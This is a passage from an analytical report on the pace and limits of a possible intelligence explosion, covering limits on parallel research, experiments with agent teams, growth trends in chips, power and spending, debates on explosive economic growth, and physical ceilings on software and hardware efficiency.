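Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely, and describes an explosion with four phases:

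1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The third phase assumes that each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each cycle added a constant amount instead, growth in that phase would be linear.

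### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a related problem. The economist, who works at Epoch AI, argues that at any moment only so much research effort can be useful:

effective effort = min(*R*, *P*)

*R* is the effort available, and *P* is the most effort that researchers can divide, coordinate and recombine with the tools they have. "Parallelization technology" is anything that raises *P*, such as software that lets a team of AI agents share a project.

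The duplication exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, but it sets no limit on how fast research can go. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make research about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more would speed it up further. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting them test many changes at once.

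*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a milder version of the idea, which it credits to Trammell. A growing AI workforce would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to split, leaving harder-to-split tasks for researchers added later. The benefit of adding researchers would then shrink gradually instead of stopping at a ceiling.

Trammell identifies two sources of the limit in AI research. The first is that experiments and training runs contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments side by side but don't make each one finish sooner. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

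According to Trammell, what happens after full automation depends on how quickly *P* rises. If *P* keeps up with the research effort available, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates, but less quickly than those models predict. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't keep raising it.

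The table illustrates this with Jones's equation and the values from the earlier example of an accelerating loop (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a first doubling of six months). It assumes that *P* is no greater than *R* at the start.

| Rise in *P* with each doubling of efficiency | Ten doublings take | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 35 months | Accelerates |
| 1.74-fold | 47 months | Accelerates slowly |
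| 1.59-fold | 60 months | Constant |
| 1.26-fold | 121 months | Slows |

The return to research, *r*, is 1.5 in every row, so an estimate above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration, though one below 1 would still rule it out with fixed inputs. Trammell thinks *P* has rarely been the main obstacle in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly enough for their ways of working together to keep up. If so, past data contain little information about *P*.

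### Experiments with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The effect of crowding is hard to separate from the effect of problems getting harder as a group makes progress. Repeating the test with better coordination tools could show how much they raise the limit on what a group can achieve in that time.

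Several teams have since run experiments of roughly this kind, mostly on other tasks. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research gave copies of an OpenAI model six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Programs built by one agent passed 19 per cent of the tests on average, and programs built by 128 agents passed 29 per cent. For the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 34 per cent with one agent to 51 per cent with 128 and 55 per cent with 1,024.

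Larger groups also worked faster. On pandoc, 8 agents took 90 minutes to pass 30 per cent of the tests, while 128 agents took 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. This figure is rough because it comes from one program and a few checkpoints, but it is below the 0.6 assumed in the table above.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that a single team of agents got worse beyond a certain size. They gave agents 12 hours on tasks that a computer could score, such as speeding up chip-level code. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, 100 agents working together did worse than 64. When agents worked separately, adding more did not make the results worse, but the best result among 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain from using about 100.

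Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent. The number of agents was the same, so better organisation alone raised what 100 agents could achieve. However, appointing one agent as manager made the teams worse. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote chip-level code that ran 2 to 28 per cent faster than code from agents exploring independently.

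On one task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for six hours cost the same as one agent running for twelve and gained several points more. Time may be a tighter constraint in AI research, where a single experiment can run for weeks.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a task much closer to Trammell's proposal, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. On that task, four agents working in parallel did no better than one, although they helped on the three other tasks. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a curve to the results of AI research agents, and the curve shows diminishing returns to both extra agents and extra time. This is weak evidence, because the curve's equation has diminishing returns built in and the data cover at most eight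 agents.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is the largest group on record, and it shows that some research can occupy thousands of agents. But OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, and its staff chose each group's version of the problem and carried ideas between groups. Nobody knows whether a hundred agents would have taken much longer.

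### Whether better AI would remove the limits

Trammell agrees that AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training. Copies can share code and experimental records directly, and presumably won't leave to start a rival company. But at present they think too much alike. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

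Automation could therefore raise *P* in a single large jump. Trammell points out that the jump would still be finite, but it might matter more than the ceiling. If *P* rose a thousandfold, the AI workforce could double ten times before reaching the new limit. In the fastest row of the table, those doublings take about three years, and efficiency would be a thousand times higher by then.

Faster chips would shorten the steps that have to happen in order, but clock speed, which largely determines how soon one calculation can follow another, has risen very little since the mid-2000s. Running more calculations in parallel doesn't shorten these steps. New chips also take years to design and manufacture, so they could contribute little to an intelligence explosion driven by software.

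Smarter researchers would need fewer trials. If better judgement reduces a series of ten three-day experiments to two, thirty days become six. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurements of judgement into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. In 88 per cent of runs, up from 51 per cent before the change, better judgement alone made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This assumes that the recent rapid improvement continues. The remaining experiments would still take time, unless AI can predict their results well enough to skip them.

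These replies give good reason to doubt that the limit is close to what human teams can manage, but much weaker reason to think that there is no limit, which singular growth would require.

### Why early measurements can't settle the matter

Suppose AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would increase about 310-fold in a year but would remain finite at every date. In the usual models, growth that speeds up like this reaches infinity at a finite date.

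A shrinking doubling time is no better as a test. In the case with fixed one-year cycles, the doubling time still falls from a year to about five weeks by year five.

Ord's conditions concern the entire future sequence of cycles, so no finite stretch of data can confirm or exclude singular growth without strong assumptions about the equation. Slow progress could later become much faster, and fast progress could become much slower. An elasticity above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it, but measurements of AI are noisy and small errors near the threshold can reverse the forecast. The choice of capability measure matters less here, because taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether its growth is singular.

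Ord also recommends tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times can fall. Governments could require leading companies to report those times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

Even if we knew whether growth would be singular, much of the danger would remain unresolved. Ord cautions that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year. A capability that now doubles once a year would double about every five weeks, and a one-month minimum for the research cycle would not prevent this.

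## How long chips, power and money can keep growing

The supply of chips, power and money for AI has been growing quickly, so AI companies haven't yet had to make progress with a fixed supply. The table gives the recent growth rate of each and the most likely obstacle to its further growth.

| Input | Growth per year | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× since 2020 | The share of the world's chips one company can get |
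| World stock of AI computing power | 3.3× since 2022 | Chip and memory factories |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | Chip and memory factories |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3× since mid-2024 | Grid connections, local opposition |
| Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI | 4× and 3× | Revenue, investors, the size of the economy |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3×, 2023–2025 | The number of able researchers |

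### Chips

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

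That rate is probably already out of date. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If it keeps growing at that pace, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they could be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

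Computing power grows because manufacturers make more chips and because each chip is better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about 20 per cent more powerful on average. Only the increase in numbers requires more factory capacity, which takes years to build. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors, is also starting to act as a constraint, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production.

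Raw computing power can understate what chips contribute to an AI workforce. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in the past year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips, mostly because companies built larger machines, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found. The stock is large enough that this could continue for some time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At a third of their peak speed, 15 million H100s could do that in 14 hours. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, a single three-month training run would need every AI chip in the world after about seven years.

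Companies would run short of chips much earlier, since they also need them for experiments and customers. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The fivefold trend may not hold for the newest models, whose training compute companies rarely disclose. In July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) still put recent leading runs at around 10^26 operations, less than the estimate for Grok 4.

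### Power

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW) to run at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI gets this figure by adding up the chips' rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. Actual consumption is lower. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* estimates that AI used around 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. All data centres together used about 1.5 per cent, according to Our World in Data.

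Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months and its computing capacity every seven months. That is 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt has improved about 1.4-fold a year. Better chips therefore slow the growth in power use but come nowhere near stopping it. Epoch AI expects the largest training run of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. The largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW, although companies could spread a run over several sites.

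Ostrovsky says the current bottleneck is connecting to the grid, more than generating power. Companies have got round it by installing gas turbines on site, which is how xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can afford the chips can usually outbid other customers for power. Data centres could also switch off some of their load when demand peaks. If they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent this way, the American grid could supply another 76 GW without new power plants. Ostrovsky points out that companies would already be doing this if it were easy.

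Neighbours of data centres have reasons to object. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's turbines in Memphis. It is harder to blame AI for higher electricity prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less in states with many data centres than in the country as a whole. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 per cent in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. If one town refuses a project, the company can move it. Widespread refusals would be a much greater obstacle, since they would rule out the easiest sites first.

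### Money, people and data

Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that investment in AI data centres, their hardware and their networks came to about 0.8 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The figure is approximate because Epoch AI counts all computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending, and some of that excess may have other causes.

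The big technology companies paid for much of this from their profits, but they are nearing the limit of what those profits can cover. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations by the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic still concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors will keep funding the growth only while they expect revenue to follow, so a year of disappointing revenue could stop it long before the economy ran out of savings.

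Staff numbers can't keep tripling every year for long either. A company with 5,000 employees would have 1.2 million after five years. AI agents are already doing some of the additional work. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI.

Data is the input with the clearest natural limit. Under Chinchilla scaling, training data grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, training needs about 2.2 times as much data each year, or eleven times as much after three years. Leading models already train on a significant share of the text on the internet, and people write new text far too slowly to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. Developers can also create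 some of their own data, for example by having models practise on problems with checkable answers.

### When the trends would run out of room

Americans use about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 490 GW. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, so the American share of the 30 GW was about 22 GW at the end of 2025. If that share doubles every year, it would have reached about 31 GW by mid-2026, or 6 per cent of the country's electricity. Actual use is lower, because chips don't always run at full load and some of those sold are still waiting for a data centre. Ostrovsky puts AI's share at "only a few percent", so 4 per cent is a reasonable starting point.

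AI spending starts at 0.8 per cent of economic output, by Juniewicz's figure. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and computing gets 1.5 times cheaper, the rate Genewein and colleagues used, spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. The economy grows around 5 per cent a year before inflation is removed, so AI's share of it grows 1.6-fold a year.

| | 10% of US electricity | 5% of US output |
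|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 4% in mid-2026 | 0.8% in early 2026 |
| Yearly growth of the share | 2× | 1.6× |
| Date it passes the threshold | Late 2027 | Start of 2030 |
| Date if the starting share is really a tenth as large | Early 2031 | Late 2034 |
| Date if each doubling takes twice as long | Early 2029 | Late 2033 |

A tenfold error in the starting share moves the date by only 3.3 years for electricity and 4.9 years for spending (ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). Whether AI uses 4 or 5 per cent of American electricity therefore hardly matters here, since the difference moves the date by about four months. The growth rate matters much more. Ostrovsky suggests that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year rather than a doubling. At that rate, AI's share would pass 10 per cent around the end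 of 2028.

Passing either threshold wouldn't stop AI progress. Air conditioning already uses 12 per cent of American electricity. But on the same trends, AI would need as much electricity as the whole country now uses by early 2031, and half of the country's economic output by late 2034. The United States has barely increased its electricity generation in decades and is very unlikely to double it in under five years. Some of the growth could move abroad, but with AI's power use doubling every year, a second country with as much electricity as the United States would add only one year. Growth in AI's power use will therefore almost certainly slow by the early 2030s, unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

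### What slower growth in compute would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

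If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at (λ/β)*g*. The horizon then grows at

γ (1 + λ/β) *g*

where γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. Everything in this expression is proportional to *g*, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Less compute means smaller models and also fewer experiments, which makes algorithms improve more slowly.

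The delay is longer for more distant goals. If the growth rate of compute halves two years from now, a goal that was three years away on the old trend will take four years, and one that was six years away will take ten. Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, under which the growth of its compute slows after about 2028. They projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and that an 80 per cent success rate would come seven years later than on the old trend.

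These dates depend on γ staying constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, estimating most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the largest models did slightly worse than predicted. This could be because developers trained them on too little data for their size, and adjusting for this improved the fit. If the slope really does flatten at higher compute, slower growth in compute would cause even longer delays.

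A bigger limitation is that the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. It has no term for research labour, so adding AI researchers cannot speed up progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecasts hold only until such an explosion begins. In an appendix they add human researchers, and the result still holds if hiring slows along with compute. But the number of AI researchers could keep growing as compute slows, because better software can let the same chips run more of them. The forecasts are therefore a good estimate of what happens if experimental compute is the bottleneck, which is disputed.

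### Whether AI could enlarge its own inputs

The projection also assumes that AI has no effect on chips, power or money. But AI could help engineers design better chips, and it could make the economy more productive, which would leave more money for chips and power plants. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues built these effects into one model. In it, progress in software, hardware and the rest of the economy can each help the others, and higher output finances more research in all three.

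Growth accelerates in such a network if the combined strength of its loops exceeds 1, even if no single loop does. (Mathematically, the combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists how strongly each part affects every other part.) A simplified case shows how the loops add up. The numbers are invented for illustration, apart from the return for chips. The AI research workforce grows through better software, cheaper computing and larger budgets:

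growth of AI workforce = growth of software efficiency + growth of computing per dollar + growth of spending

Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 per cent.

- AI does all software research, with a return *r* of 0.75. Software efficiency eventually rises by 0.75 per cent.
- AI does 5 per cent of chip research. If the return is about 5, as the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply for transistor density, computing per dollar rises by 0.25 per cent.
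- AI does 5 per cent of the work in the wider economy, and companies spend a fixed share of output on AI. Spending rises by 0.05 per cent.

The total is 1.05, so a 1 per cent increase in the AI workforce leads to a further increase of slightly more than 1 per cent. Growth therefore accelerates, whereas it would have slowed with software research alone. Hardware research makes most of the difference, because its historical return was so high that automating even a twentieth of it matters.

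In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, this example's levels of automation lead to singular growth within six years, but the simulation doesn't predict when companies will reach those levels. Ord proved that any fixed minimum delay rules out singular growth, so hardware and investment would have to respond faster and faster without limit. In practice, a program can spread to every data centre in a day, but a better transistor can't be used until the next generation of chips, which takes years. The hardware loop could therefore be strong over a decade and still contribute little in the first two or three years.

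Funding can increase more quickly. By Ostrovsky's figures, revenue at Anthropic, the fastest-growing AI company, rose about tenfold a year up to mid-2026, while its compute spending rose fourfold. Such revenue can finance rapid growth at one company, but customers would have spent much of that money on something else. The whole economy can supply exponentially more chips and power only if total output grows much faster.

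### Explosive growth across the whole economy

Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring the feedback loop in which more output leads to more researchers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found explosive growth hard to rule out if AI can do all human work. Both works define explosive growth as about 30 per cent a year, enough to double the world economy in under three years.

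Their reasoning can be put as a sum of two elasticities. If AI can replace workers, an economy can build more of both its workers and its machines. Let α be the elasticity of output with respect to all the inputs it can build. It would be 1 if nothing else mattered, and it is lower if land, minerals or other fixed resources hold production back. More output also pays for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu took a return to research of 0.32 from the figures of Bloom and colleagues for the American economy, so growth accelerates if

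α + 0.32 > 1

or if α is above 0.68. Suppose α is 0.8. Doubling all workers and machines raises output only 1.74-fold, because of the fixed resources. But doubling research raises productivity by another factor of 1.25. Output therefore rises 2.17-fold, more than enough to double the inputs again. At an α of 0.6 the same doubling would raise output only 1.89-fold, and growth would slow.

In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond doubts that the return to research would stay at 0.32 as the number of AI researchers multiplied. He compares them to guest workers in Qatar, whose supply is so large that each additional one adds very little. The comparison isn't quite fair because, in the model, factories and equipment multiply along with the workers. But he is right that nobody has measured the return at anything like that scale.

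Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one industry don't produce increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza more and more efficiently, but people would eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those, so hamburger makers may have to find their own improvements. This is a serious problem for narrow technologies, but less of one for AI that can do every kind of work, since a more efficient AI worker would help both industries.

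He also asks who would buy all the output. People have only 24 hours a day in which to consume things, and he notes that even Jay Leno can't drive all his many cars. If owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, which could eventually limit growth. But investment counts as output too, and companies could put many years of growth into chips, power plants and factories before they ran out of uses for them. A government with military reasons to build would depend even less on consumers.

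Hammond's last objection relies on Philippon's evidence that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If so, AI would increase the yearly amount, as electricity did, and growth would speed up for a time before its percentage rate fell again. Hammond still expects the acceleration to be "quite dramatic", but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent. Philippon's evidence comes from a period when people did the research, so it can't show what happens when AI does it.

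The economist Matt Clancy is closer to the middle. In *The Great Inflection?*, he and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. They set a lower bar for explosive growth, ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Income per person would then grow by 20 per cent a year, rising as much in ten years as it previously did in about 90. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65 per cent and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

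Clancy mainly argues that people have been automating work for a century without growth accelerating. He describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventing anything requires a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year and the displaced workers help with the rest, each remaining task gets 1 per cent more workers. If each task also gets 1 per cent harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 per cent. Growth accelerates only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

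Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and often forced companies to reorganise the rest, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Companies can also increase computing power as fast as they can pay for it. He thought explosive growth was likely even if a quarter of all tasks always remained beyond AI, because output could still rise by one or two orders of magnitude.

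The size of that rise depends on how well more work on some tasks makes up for less on others. We can check it roughly with the production function from the debate over experiments, which has the exponent ρ. Suppose AI does unlimited amounts of three-quarters of the tasks, and all the workers move to the remaining quarter, so those tasks get four times as many workers as before.

| How tasks combine | Highest possible output | Years of growth at 20% |
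|---|---|---|
| Every task is indispensable (ρ → −∞) | 4 times today's | 8 |
| ρ = −1 | 16 times | 15 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 64 times | 23 |

In the first row, Clancy's case, growth would stop before lasting the decade that the definition requires. In the other two rows, it would meet the definition, although human work would eventually hold it back. Neither side has good evidence on ρ for a change this large.

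The speed of automation matters as much as the ceiling. A 16-fold rise spread over a century adds less than 3 percentage points to yearly growth. Besiroglu expected automation to take decades at most, because he thought compute would grow from enough for the first 20 per cent of tasks to enough for 90 per cent within a few decades. This forecast depended on compute continuing to grow rapidly. At the present pace, AI would need more electricity and money than today's economy could provide within five to ten years, so the economy would have to start growing faster before then, or automation would have to continue with much slower growth in compute.

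## How much room for improvement is left

Even with unlimited money, AI could not improve forever. A process can keep accelerating only while it is far below the highest level it could reach, so explosive growth needs an enormous amount of room for improvement. Faster growth also uses up that room sooner.

We can measure the room for improvement in doublings. A tenfold gain, or one order of magnitude, is about 3.3 doublings, so ten orders of magnitude are about 33. At threefold growth a year, each doubling takes 7.6 months and all 33 take 21 years. The table compares this with the earlier example of an accelerating loop (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4), in which the first doubling also takes 7.6 months but each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before.

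| Room | Doublings | Time at constant growth | Time with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 7 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 17 | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 33 | 21 years | 4.8 years |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 53 | 34 years | 4.9 years |

In the accelerating case, raising an already high ceiling on efficiency allows much more total growth but barely delays its end. Raising the ceiling from ten orders of magnitude to sixteen adds only 17 days, during which efficiency rises another millionfold. If research cycles had a minimum length, those last doublings would take much longer.

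### Low ceilings and high ones

Some parts of AI development are already close to their limits. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity has one doubling left, and one that uses 90 per cent can gain only another 11 per cent. Developers can also save energy by calculating with shorter numbers. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that the energy cost of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts it by a factor of 16. Moving from 4 bits to one, the minimum, would save only another factor of 16, even if such crude arithmetic were good enough for AI.

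Training methods have improved much more without reaching an obvious limit. They became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 14 doublings, according to the estimate that the MIT group tried to explain.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several limits on AI progress, some much lower than others. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other algorithm on the same hardware. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence.

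### Software and human learning

Nobody knows how good a training method could be, so estimates of how much software can improve start from how people learn. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, considers a hypothetical AI that can do all AI research and took 10^28 operations to train. It assumes that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, or roughly 10^15 a second for 30 years. Human learning would then be 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more efficient than the AI's training. To allow for uncertainty, Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

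It then estimates how much better than human learning a training method could be.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000× |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10× |
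| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30× |
| Better communication between researchers | 3 to 10× |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Forethought considered 14 extreme and thought some gains might overlap, so it lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

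The first row matters most. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses, which Forethought treats as parameters, but it receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it takes in one a second. The scaling rule would call for about two million times more. But the rule comes from language models and may not apply to brains, and one piece of data a second is an arbitrary choice. At a thousand a second, the shortfall would be only 2,000-fold.

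Several other rows are little more than guesses, as Forethought acknowledges. The comparison with human learning also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. An AI developer would have to find a comparably good starting point.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the room for improvement at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. This assumes that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. Leading training runs were still closer to 10^26 in mid-2026, and starting from that figure would lower the midpoint to 10. If better methods let a smaller training run produce an AI that can automate research, those methods have already used up some of the room for improvement.

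Any of these totals would be far larger than the gains seen so far. Forethought cites a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level, and knew of no much larger example. Even the newer figure of 700-fold is less than three orders of magnitude. But these figures measure the reduction in compute needed to reproduce an old capability, while Forethought's ceiling is on how much capability a fixed amount of compute can produce. Reductions in compute may run out sooner, since no software could make a pocket calculator match a human expert.

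### Chips and Landauer's bound

The limits on hardware have a firmer basis in physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

*k* *T* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

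Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why erasing a bit usually produces heat. Erasing sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the computer's memory no longer shows which it was. The laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between them must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of atoms, which is heat.

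The bound applies only to operations that cannot be undone from their results. It doesn't apply to adding one stored number to another, because subtracting it restores the original. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), Landauer thought most real computation would need many irreversible steps, until Bennett showed in 1973 how to convert any program into a reversible one. The converted program has to keep a copy of its input. In principle the program could use almost no energy, but some of the proposed machines would have to run extremely slowly, and others would need isolation from all outside heat and noise.

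In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) review laboratory attempts to reach the Landauer bound. Switching a single logic gate in a commercial chip takes at least 35,000 times as much energy as the bound, based on figures from Ho and colleagues.

Davidson and colleagues convert the bound into a limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses at least eight bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They put today's chips at 10^13, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

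The technology in today's processors, called CMOS, probably has a much lower ceiling. Ho and colleagues added up the two main energy costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor needs at least ten times Landauer's minimum to work reliably, and even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

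The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 16 years.

Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. Even if the chips were free, computing would become only 11 times cheaper. Reducing the cost further would require more efficient chips or cheaper electricity.

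### Energy and the combined room

Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They suggest that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined 300,000-fold increase. Collecting all the sun's output would multiply this by another billion. Shortages of chips, grid connections and money would slow growth long before AI reached these limits.

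The next table assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year and chip efficiency 40 per cent a year. It also assumes that power doubles every year, which is the growth rate Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports for the power needed to train leading models.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Doublings | Years at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^13 | 43 | 27 |
| CMOS chips | 207 | 8 | 16 |
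| All irreversible chips, including CMOS | 3 million | 22 | 44 |
| Energy on Earth | 300,000 | 18 | 18 |
| Additional energy from the sun | 10^9 | 30 | 30 |

These gains multiply, so software, irreversible chips and energy on Earth together allow about 25 orders of magnitude of improvement. A software intelligence explosion could use only the software gains in the first row, which are also the least certain.

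### Why early data barely reveal the ceiling

The simplest equation for growth with a ceiling is the logistic equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A* (1 − *A*/*K*)

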